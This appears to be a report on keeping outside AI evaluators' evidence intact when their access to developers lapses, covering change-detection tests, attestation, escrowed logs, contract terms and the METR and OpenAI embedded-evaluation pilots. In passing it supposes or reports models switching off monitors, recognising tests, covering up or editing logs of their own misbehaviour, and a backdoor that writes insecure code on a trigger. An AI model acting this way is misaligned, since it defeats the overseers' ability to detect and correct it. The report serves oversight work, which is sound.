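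OpenAI has offered something similar, a code in its API responses that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 responses to one fixed prompt, collected under six model names between March and May 2026. The responses under each name contained between 37 and 223 different codes, even when the name included a date and was supposed to refer to a fixed version. No code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of the responses under any name.

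The codes probably changed much more often than the models did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 19 OpenAI services in 2025 and detected no change in any of them. One was a dated version of GPT-4o that returned 129 codes in the later study. The comparison isn't conclusive because the studies covered different months. Still, many of the codes may reflect only a change of server or software, and an evaluator can't tell from the code which changes matter.

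The evaluator can instead test the service directly, by saving its answers before a gap and asking the same questions afterwards. Suppose an updated model answers a fraction p of all prompts differently, and its answers are otherwise perfectly repeatable. If the evaluator picks n prompts at random, the chance that every answer matches, so that the update goes unnoticed, is:

(1 − p)^n

With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

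| Share of prompts with a different answer | Chance that 300 prompts all match | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost zero | About 30 |
| 1% | 5% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 99.97% | About 3 million |

Random prompts would almost certainly miss a change that affects one prompt in a million, and such a change could still be serious. For example, someone might have trained the model to write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a particular company. Random prompts would be very unlikely to include that company's name, though an evaluator who suspected the change could test the name directly.

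An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two small public models and to their own copies of those models. They set the models to always choose the most likely next token, which should remove any randomness, but the services' outputs never exactly matched those from the local copies. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition varies with the hardware and the number of requests being handled, which slightly changes the result. An evaluator who treated every mismatch as a new model would raise constant false alarms.

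### Comparing patterns of answers

Statistical tests deal with this by comparing many answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) took 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and had both a trusted copy of a model and the version under test continue each passage about ten times. They compared the continuations token by token. If the two models are the same, their continuations should resemble each other about as closely as repeated continuations from one model do.

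The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The changes tested included quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money, and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantisation. It always detected when one model replaced another, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected only about 75 per cent of the time.

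Gao and colleagues also applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because the provider may have quantised the model or made a mistake in its settings. An evaluator without a trusted copy of the model can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, which suits someone who expects to lose access.

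Tests that use log-probabilities are more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. On small public models, it could detect a single step of further training. Running the test every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

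The method is so sensitive because further training usually changes all the weights a little. This shifts the probabilities on nearly every prompt, even if few of the visible answers change, so the formula above underestimates this kind of test. But a new filter that blocks only questions about pathogens would leave the response to "x" unchanged, so an evaluator would still have to ask about pathogens to notice it.

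Researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two providers didn't reply to questions about suspected changes, and two declined to give details. Only 23 per cent of the services that the researchers could reach on one large platform returned log-probabilities.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It involves finding prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that its answer varies between attempts. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. Sending five such prompts three times each gave a score of 0.9, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection.

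Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public announcement that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. An evaluator who lost special access but could still buy ordinary access could use such checks to learn roughly when a model changed, though not how.

Other researchers try to identify the model outright. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this from one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color", because a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. Of 96 services, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One of the other four had substituted a different model, one may have differed only in its reasoning settings, and two remained unexplained.

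### When only some answers come from another model

A change is harder to detect when the provider sends only some requests to the new model, which it may do for an honest reason such as a gradual launch. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of a model's answers with those of a quantised version, the test from *Model Equality Testing* did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem differently, by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A provider's ordinary settings can make a whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the test corrects for that and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

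The researchers simulated services that answered 10 per cent of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. On 26 services that appeared honest, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues' test, detected no substitutions when the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

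However, the new test failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, which closely resembles an unannounced or delayed update. It missed every 10 per cent substitution in longer answers and caught a 25 per cent substitution only 7 per cent of the time. The tester must also be able to run the claimed model, which outside evaluators usually can't do with a closed model unless the developer helps.

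A dishonest provider could defeat most of these tests by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts, keeping others secret, and replacing prompts regularly. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while those to the secret ones change, the provider has probably adapted to the test. But a pass is still weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test from Gao and colleagues does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

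Access to a model's internal activity can help auditors detect cheating. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This access was decisive for detecting the substitution, and activity from the earliest layers helped most. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so the results are only suggestive for frontier models.

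### Replaying a saved answer

An evaluator with the original weights can also check whether a particular model produced a saved transcript. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, settings and seed, a second run should choose nearly all the same tokens.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched in such replays. The method could distinguish a heavily quantised model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text, so an evaluator could check many transcripts with fairly little computation.

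Replays combined with commitments could help connect a model with its use during a gap. If the developer had committed to a checkpoint and to its logs, including the seeds, the evaluator could pick log entries at random and replay them on that checkpoint. A close match would be good evidence that the checkpoint generated those entries, but it would not show whether the developer had left out others. This use of the method is an inference, and *DiFR* did not test it.

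### Hardware that records which model ran

Statistical tests detect a different model only with some probability. Secure hardware can give stronger evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to alter it unnoticed. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The protected system loads the program and the weights, and computes a hash of each.
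2. The hardware signs a statement containing these codes, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The program signs every answer with a second key, which the statement ties to that program and those weights.
4. The evaluator checks the signatures and compares the code for the weights with the one the developer lodged earlier.

Attestation uses a statement containing codes computed from the model's weights and other parts of its configuration. If the developer changes anything the statement covers, the codes change too, so the evaluator can detect the change without seeing the weights or guessing which prompts would reveal it. But if the statement doesn't cover a filter that runs on another machine, the developer can still change that filter unnoticed.

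*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to safety tests. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into the secure hardware. The hardware runs the tests, and the signed results go into a public registry. Users can then check that the model they are using is the one that produced those results.

The extra computing load appears to be modest. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a small Llama model on one chip produced about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second when it handled 64 requests at once, and 15 per cent fewer with a single request. The first token took 9 to 16 per cent longer to arrive. Frontier models run on many connected chips, so these figures may not apply to them.

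Setting up the system is a bigger obstacle. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in May 2026 that the infrastructure for managing the keys did not yet exist for AI systems at commercial scale. Developers must also agree to take part, and evaluators must trust the hardware's manufacturer. A developer that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this reliance on hardware. They let a developer prove mathematically that the model it committed to produced an answer, without revealing the weights. So far, they are much too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

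### Checking a training record

A commitment to the final weights doesn't show how the developer trained them. One proposal, known as proof of learning, is to check the training record by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data, settings and random seeds it used between them. It commits to all of this as training proceeds. The evaluator later picks a checkpoint, repeats the training from there to the next one, and compares the result with the saved version.

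Suppose the record has 1,000 equal segments and the evaluator repeats 50 of them, which takes about 5 per cent of the original computing. If the developer falsified ten segments, the evaluator has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one. If it falsified only one, the chance is 5 per cent. Evaluators could improve their chances by choosing segments in which the model's behaviour changed suddenly. However, repeating even a small share of a frontier model's training could cost millions of dollars.

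Here too, rounding prevents the repeated segment from exactly reproducing the saved checkpoint, so the evaluator has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change within that allowance. The evaluator would also need the training data and similar hardware, both of which developers guard closely. No frontier developer appears to offer outsiders this kind of check, and it seems further from practical use than attestation.

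A simpler option is for the developer to commit to the training record without repeating any of the training. An evaluator could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the record after a problem came to light, but would still depend on the developer having made the record honestly.

### Models that nobody declared

None of these tools can reveal a model that the evaluator doesn't know about. Suppose a developer declares 20 checkpoints and commits to all of them. Every code matches, attestation shows that the public service runs the twentieth, and the repeated training segments agree with the record. The developer could still have trained another model on other machines and used it internally.

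Nuclear seals have the same limit, since they help show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete. Attestation doesn't remove this limit. Even if every signed statement the evaluator receives is true, the developer can run an undeclared model on computers that produce no such statements.

An evaluator looking for an undeclared model would need evidence from outside the developer's list, such as total computing use. If a company's chips could have done 100 units of work during a gap and its declared projects account for 70, the other 30 need an explanation. The chips may have stood idle, or the company may have trained something it didn't declare. Inspectors in South Africa used electricity records in a similar way to check how much uranium a plant could have enriched.

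This comparison might expose a large training run, but it would probably miss smaller ones. A developer could use a tiny fraction of its computing power to train a declared model a little further, and copying the weights to another machine would take almost none.

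## Designing access that survives an interruption

An evaluator can examine only the checkpoints the developer has saved and the logs nobody has deleted. It may be too late to ask for either once access stops, so the evaluator and developer need to agree beforehand what each will do during an interruption. They have no standard agreement to copy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, notes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

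### Nine terms to agree in advance

The terms in the table are inferred from the losses that nuclear inspectors and AI evaluators have suffered. No published agreement appears to contain all of them.

| Term | Loss it would limit | Main cost | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before access ends | Tests left unfinished | An evaluator stays on after the company wants it gone | A government that orders an immediate halt |
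| Final baseline test | Doubt about the model's state when the gap began | Several days of staff time and computing | A developer that supplies a version its staff don't use |
| Duty to keep checkpoints and logs | Evidence of training and internal use | Storage, and privacy risks for people named in the logs | The developer, or an AI agent that can edit its own logs |
| Recording that continues during a dispute | The history of the gap | The company records things it may later have to hand over | Whoever controls the recording |
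| Copies or commitments held by a third party | Unnoticed deletion or editing | Each full copy is another target for thieves | A developer that deposits false or incomplete records |
| More than one evaluator | The only outside view of a model | Duplicated work, and more people who know secrets | Anyone with the power to exclude all of them together |
| Handover notes | What only the evaluator's staff know | A few hours a week | A developer that keeps the notes on its own laptops |
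| Timetable for re-verification | Further delay after access returns | Delay to other tests, and perhaps to a release | A developer that releases the model first |
| Right to publish what could not be assessed | False reassurance for the public | Embarrassment for the company | A developer that redacts the explanation, or an evaluator afraid to give one |

How much notice an evaluator needs depends on how long its tests take. The UK institute's lightest tier of testing takes up to two weeks, so 14 days' notice would be enough for one round. Developers will want an exception for security emergencies, and a government may give no notice, as with the order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. An evaluator can prepare for this by running a short baseline test every week, so that its last result is at most seven days old when access stops.

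The baseline test should use tasks, settings and software that the evaluator can run again after regaining access. The developer should also save the exact checkpoint and configuration tested, so that the evaluator can later run the old and new versions side by side. If the old version scores the same as before, any difference between the two versions' scores comes from the model, not the test.

The duty to keep records could be modelled on the litigation hold, which company lawyers already use. A company that expects a lawsuit suspends its routine deletion of relevant documents until the case is over. An access agreement could include a similar hold that starts automatically when access stops and ends when the evaluator has finished re-verifying. The hold would need to apply to software as well as staff. METR's *Updates* summarises a warning from October 2026 that AI systems might start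 covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour. METR recommends treating the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

Continued recording helps only if the evaluator eventually gets the recordings. In 2021, monitoring cameras in Iran kept running, but Iran held the data. An escrow agent, a neutral party that would hold the logs, could reduce this problem. The developer would encrypt each day's logs, send them to the agent and keep the key. Neither the agent nor anyone who hacked it could read the logs, and the developer could no longer destroy them. The developer could still refuse to hand over the key, but the refusal would be obvious. It could also deposit worthless files, so the evaluator should open the logs from a few randomly chosen days while relations are still good.

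Giving an outside agent an encrypted copy of the weights is harder to justify, because anyone who stole both the copy and the key could run the model. A cryptographic commitment is safer because the agent holds only a short code, but the evaluator then relies on the developer to keep the weights.

A second evaluator is useful if it still has access when the first loses it. In September 2026 the UK institute was reportedly denied access to new models, as Kelly described, but METR still published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of one of them, Claude Opus 5.5. However, METR and the institute test different things, so one could stand in for the other only if they had already run some of the same tests.

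Handover notes should record which versions the evaluator tested, what it still wanted to check, which records exist and who inside the company knows about them. The evaluator may lose notes stored on the company's computers when it loses access, but notes stored on its own computers may contain the company's secrets. The notes may also describe unpublished tests that the company could train its models to pass. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of situation a "mutual privacy problem", because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Storing an encrypted copy with the escrow agent would suit both sides.

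The timetable should start with whatever could disappear soonest, usually logs, and then move on to the saved checkpoints. It should also pause the evaluator's allotted time during a gap in access, so that an evaluator with a four-month contract doesn't lose the time it was shut out.

If evaluators have the right to publish what they could not assess, they can stop readers from assuming that they looked and found nothing wrong. Publishing this does not recover the missing evidence.

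### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment, which should make it easier for METR to hear about a changed filter or a useful log.

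Anthropic has given up any veto over what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Three weeks later, METR published a report assessing how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR disclosed that the company could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one announced in October. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed. Readers can see roughly where evidence is missing, but another evaluator couldn't take over the work from the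 published version.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, so it can compare new findings with earlier ones. It took a similar approach with a group of companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment designed to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Regular assessments shorten the period left unassessed when access is interrupted.

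The terms Сизов reports do not include an end date, a notice period or a duty to preserve records if the arrangement stops, though the contract may. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early talks with other organisations, so another organisation may eventually be able to substitute for METR.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the access fell short of Altman's promise.

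| Organisation | Subject | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
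| Goodfire | What models' internal activity shows about their training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can read models' full reasoning, many old transcripts and some of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

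If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This lets Transluce go above the managers who restricted its access, though the committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation and the published terms set no deadline for resolving a dispute. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

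Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders may therefore never learn about a problem in such a model, and they have no public version to test. This restriction is serious because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

Under an unusual condition, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, meaning a formal statement from the company. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in January. If the logs for that week survive, Apollo can check them and publish the finding. If OpenAI has deleted them, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

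OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

Conversations with staff are restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

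OpenAI's programme has four evaluators, but that gives it limited protection because each has its own subject. METR's work on the large training run overlaps somewhat with Apollo's, but Goodfire couldn't take over Apollo's questions about internal use. The pilots handle limits on publishing and disputes better than they handle early endings. Transluce's terms don't cover notice, early termination or keeping records, and none of the main headings in OpenAI's protocols concerns a pilot that stops early.

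Publication can also be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But agreements should set a maximum delay for findings about a model's behaviour, because otherwise the public may learn about them only after the company has moved on to another model.

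### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the pilots were announced, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

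Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. He also said he was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have planned to widen the access later. But in its November announcement, OpenAI had promised that the first stage would include access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them. If Meinke described the offer correctly, it was narrower than this promise. In the reported reply, Chen disputes Meinke's description but does not say what OpenAI intended to provide.

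Narrowing an evaluator's access counts as an interruption if the evaluator was due to see more, and the November announcement gave Apollo good reason to expect more. The loss would be substantial. Apollo might learn from one part of one model's training whether that part rewarded subversion, but it would learn little about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, another of the four claims it planned to assess. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims" in Apollo's assessment.

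Apollo's willingness to speak up has been useful because the public learned about the problem while OpenAI could still fix it. However, speaking up did not by itself get Apollo more access, and Chen's response suggests that it can strain a relationship the evaluator depends on. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

### What laws and pledges add

Anthropic and OpenAI entered into their arrangements voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but it provides firmer support. Signatories commit to using qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or they have searched and can't find anyone suitable. A six-week interruption lasts 30 business days, so it could take up all of the code's 20-day minimum for most evaluations.

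The code's transparency chapter commits signatories to keeping old versions of their model documentation until ten years after release. This could help a returning evaluator work out which model version was which, but the evaluator would still need checkpoints and logs to find out how a model had behaved.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Unless it becomes law, it gives evaluators no right of access and does not require developers to keep records.

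The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge by companies. Anthropic, a signatory, says it includes a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the accord with a pilot lasting a few weeks, and an evaluator who lost access halfway through would have trouble showing that the company had broken it.

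A law could require developers to preserve records whenever an outside evaluator loses access, without forcing them to let the evaluator back in. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a right of access, and it would prevent many of the permanent losses. Nuclear safeguards agreements already work partly this way, since they require states to keep records for five years whether or not inspectors are on site. But the law would be hard to enforce, because without occasional access nobody outside the company would know whether it was keeping the right files.

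### Security, secrecy and independence

Every outsider with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. To limit what a leak could reveal, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and only a small group inside the organisation can see information at the strictest level (METR, 2026).

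Evaluators can also cause harm without leaking anything. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards, so a set-up mistake by an evaluator can be more dangerous than one by an ordinary customer.

These risks are a good argument for testing on the developer's premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI now arrange. They are a weaker argument against allowing any outside access, because developers' own systems are vulnerable too. A *Financial Times* report summarised by EconoTimes described both companies' systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers. The risks also count against storing full copies of the weights in several places, so it is usually better to deposit a commitment or an encrypted log.

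Contracts are less able to protect access from national security restrictions, because a government can override what the developer and evaluator agreed. Officials may have good reason to stop foreign staff from testing a model that can find flaws in government systems. They could still let a security-cleared domestic evaluator keep the records and run the baseline test. The government could pressure that evaluator, so a foreign evaluator should be able to repeat some of the work once the restriction ends.

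An evaluator that works inside a company for months may also become less independent. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR's researchers are there by invitation. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, likewise notes questions about independence and transparency.

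METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide model access and free use, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is meant mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. Goodfire is therefore a poor substitute for an evaluator whose job is to judge the company, though its work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

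Money is also a constraint. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $200 million a year. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit but must cover work on several companies. Keeping evaluators inside every frontier developer would be expensive. The terms that protect against a gap in access cost much less, because most involve keeping files the developer has already made.

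### A six-week cut-off, with and without the terms

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has a 17-week contract to work inside a developer. In one of its tests, the model tries to switch off a monitor in 24 of 400 runs, or 6 per cent. The developer saves a checkpoint every week but normally keeps only the latest, and it deletes logs of internal use after 30 days. At the end of week 8, the developer suspends access for six weeks because of a dispute over scope.

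Without the terms, access stops the same afternoon. The evaluator last ran its test two weeks earlier, so when access resumes, it has a gap of eight weeks in its results. The current model tries to switch off the monitor in 4 of 400 runs, or 1 per cent. The rate has fallen too far for chance to explain, but the evaluator can't tell whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise the test. It can't go back and test the earlier checkpoints because they are gone.

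The logs for the first 12 days of the gap are also gone. If the two sides argue about access to the rest for another fortnight, the logs for the first 26 days will be gone, leaving 16 of the 42 days. The contract also has only three weeks left. The evaluator's report might accurately state that the rate fell from 6 to 1 per cent, and many readers would take that as good news.

Under the terms, the developer gives 14 days' notice before interrupting access, and the evaluator repeats its test on the last day. A hold on deletion then starts automatically. When access resumes, the evaluator tests the checkpoint from that last day and the six saved since, all with the same software.

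| Checkpoint | Tried to switch off the monitor (of 400 runs) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day access stopped | 24 | 6% |
| End of week 1 of the gap | 28 | 7% |
| End of week 2 | 36 | 9% |
| End of week 3 | 56 | 14% |
| End of week 4 | 8 | 2% |
| End of week 5 | 4 | 1% |
| End of week 6 | 4 | 1% |

The model got worse for three weeks and then suddenly got better. The developer recorded that it added training examples in week 4 that penalised attempts to switch off monitors. The evaluator therefore has a reason to check whether the training removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it, and can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the change.

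It also knows where to look in the logs. Suppose staff gave the model a million tasks in week 3, and it tried to disable a monitor in 20 of them. An evaluator who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of those attempts. The evaluator would need to search all the transcripts automatically, as Anthropic did when it looked for past incidents, so the agreement has to provide computing power as well as the files.

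The seven checkpoints need only 14 terabytes of extra storage, at 2 terabytes each. The delay is a bigger problem. If re-verification takes four weeks, the evaluator can't finish it in the three weeks left on the original contract. Because the contract's clock stopped during the gap, the evaluator has nine weeks, which leaves five for the rest of its work, but its final report comes six weeks late. Transluce's entire pilot lasts six weeks, so a gap this long would leave it no time without a clause that stops the clock.

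The evaluator still loses the chance to intervene early. If it had been on site in week 3, it could have asked the developer to restrict the model before staff gave the model more work. Instead, it learns about the problem at least three weeks later, when it can only find out what happened. If employees discussed the problem without writing anything down, the evaluator has to rely on their memories.

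A government order could defeat more of the terms. The developer might have to end access within hours, officials might classify the logs, and an escrow agent in the same country would have to obey the order too. With weekly testing, the evaluator would still have a result from the week before access ended. It would also have the codes for any checkpoints the developer had committed to before the order, and could use them to check the files if it was ever allowed to see them.
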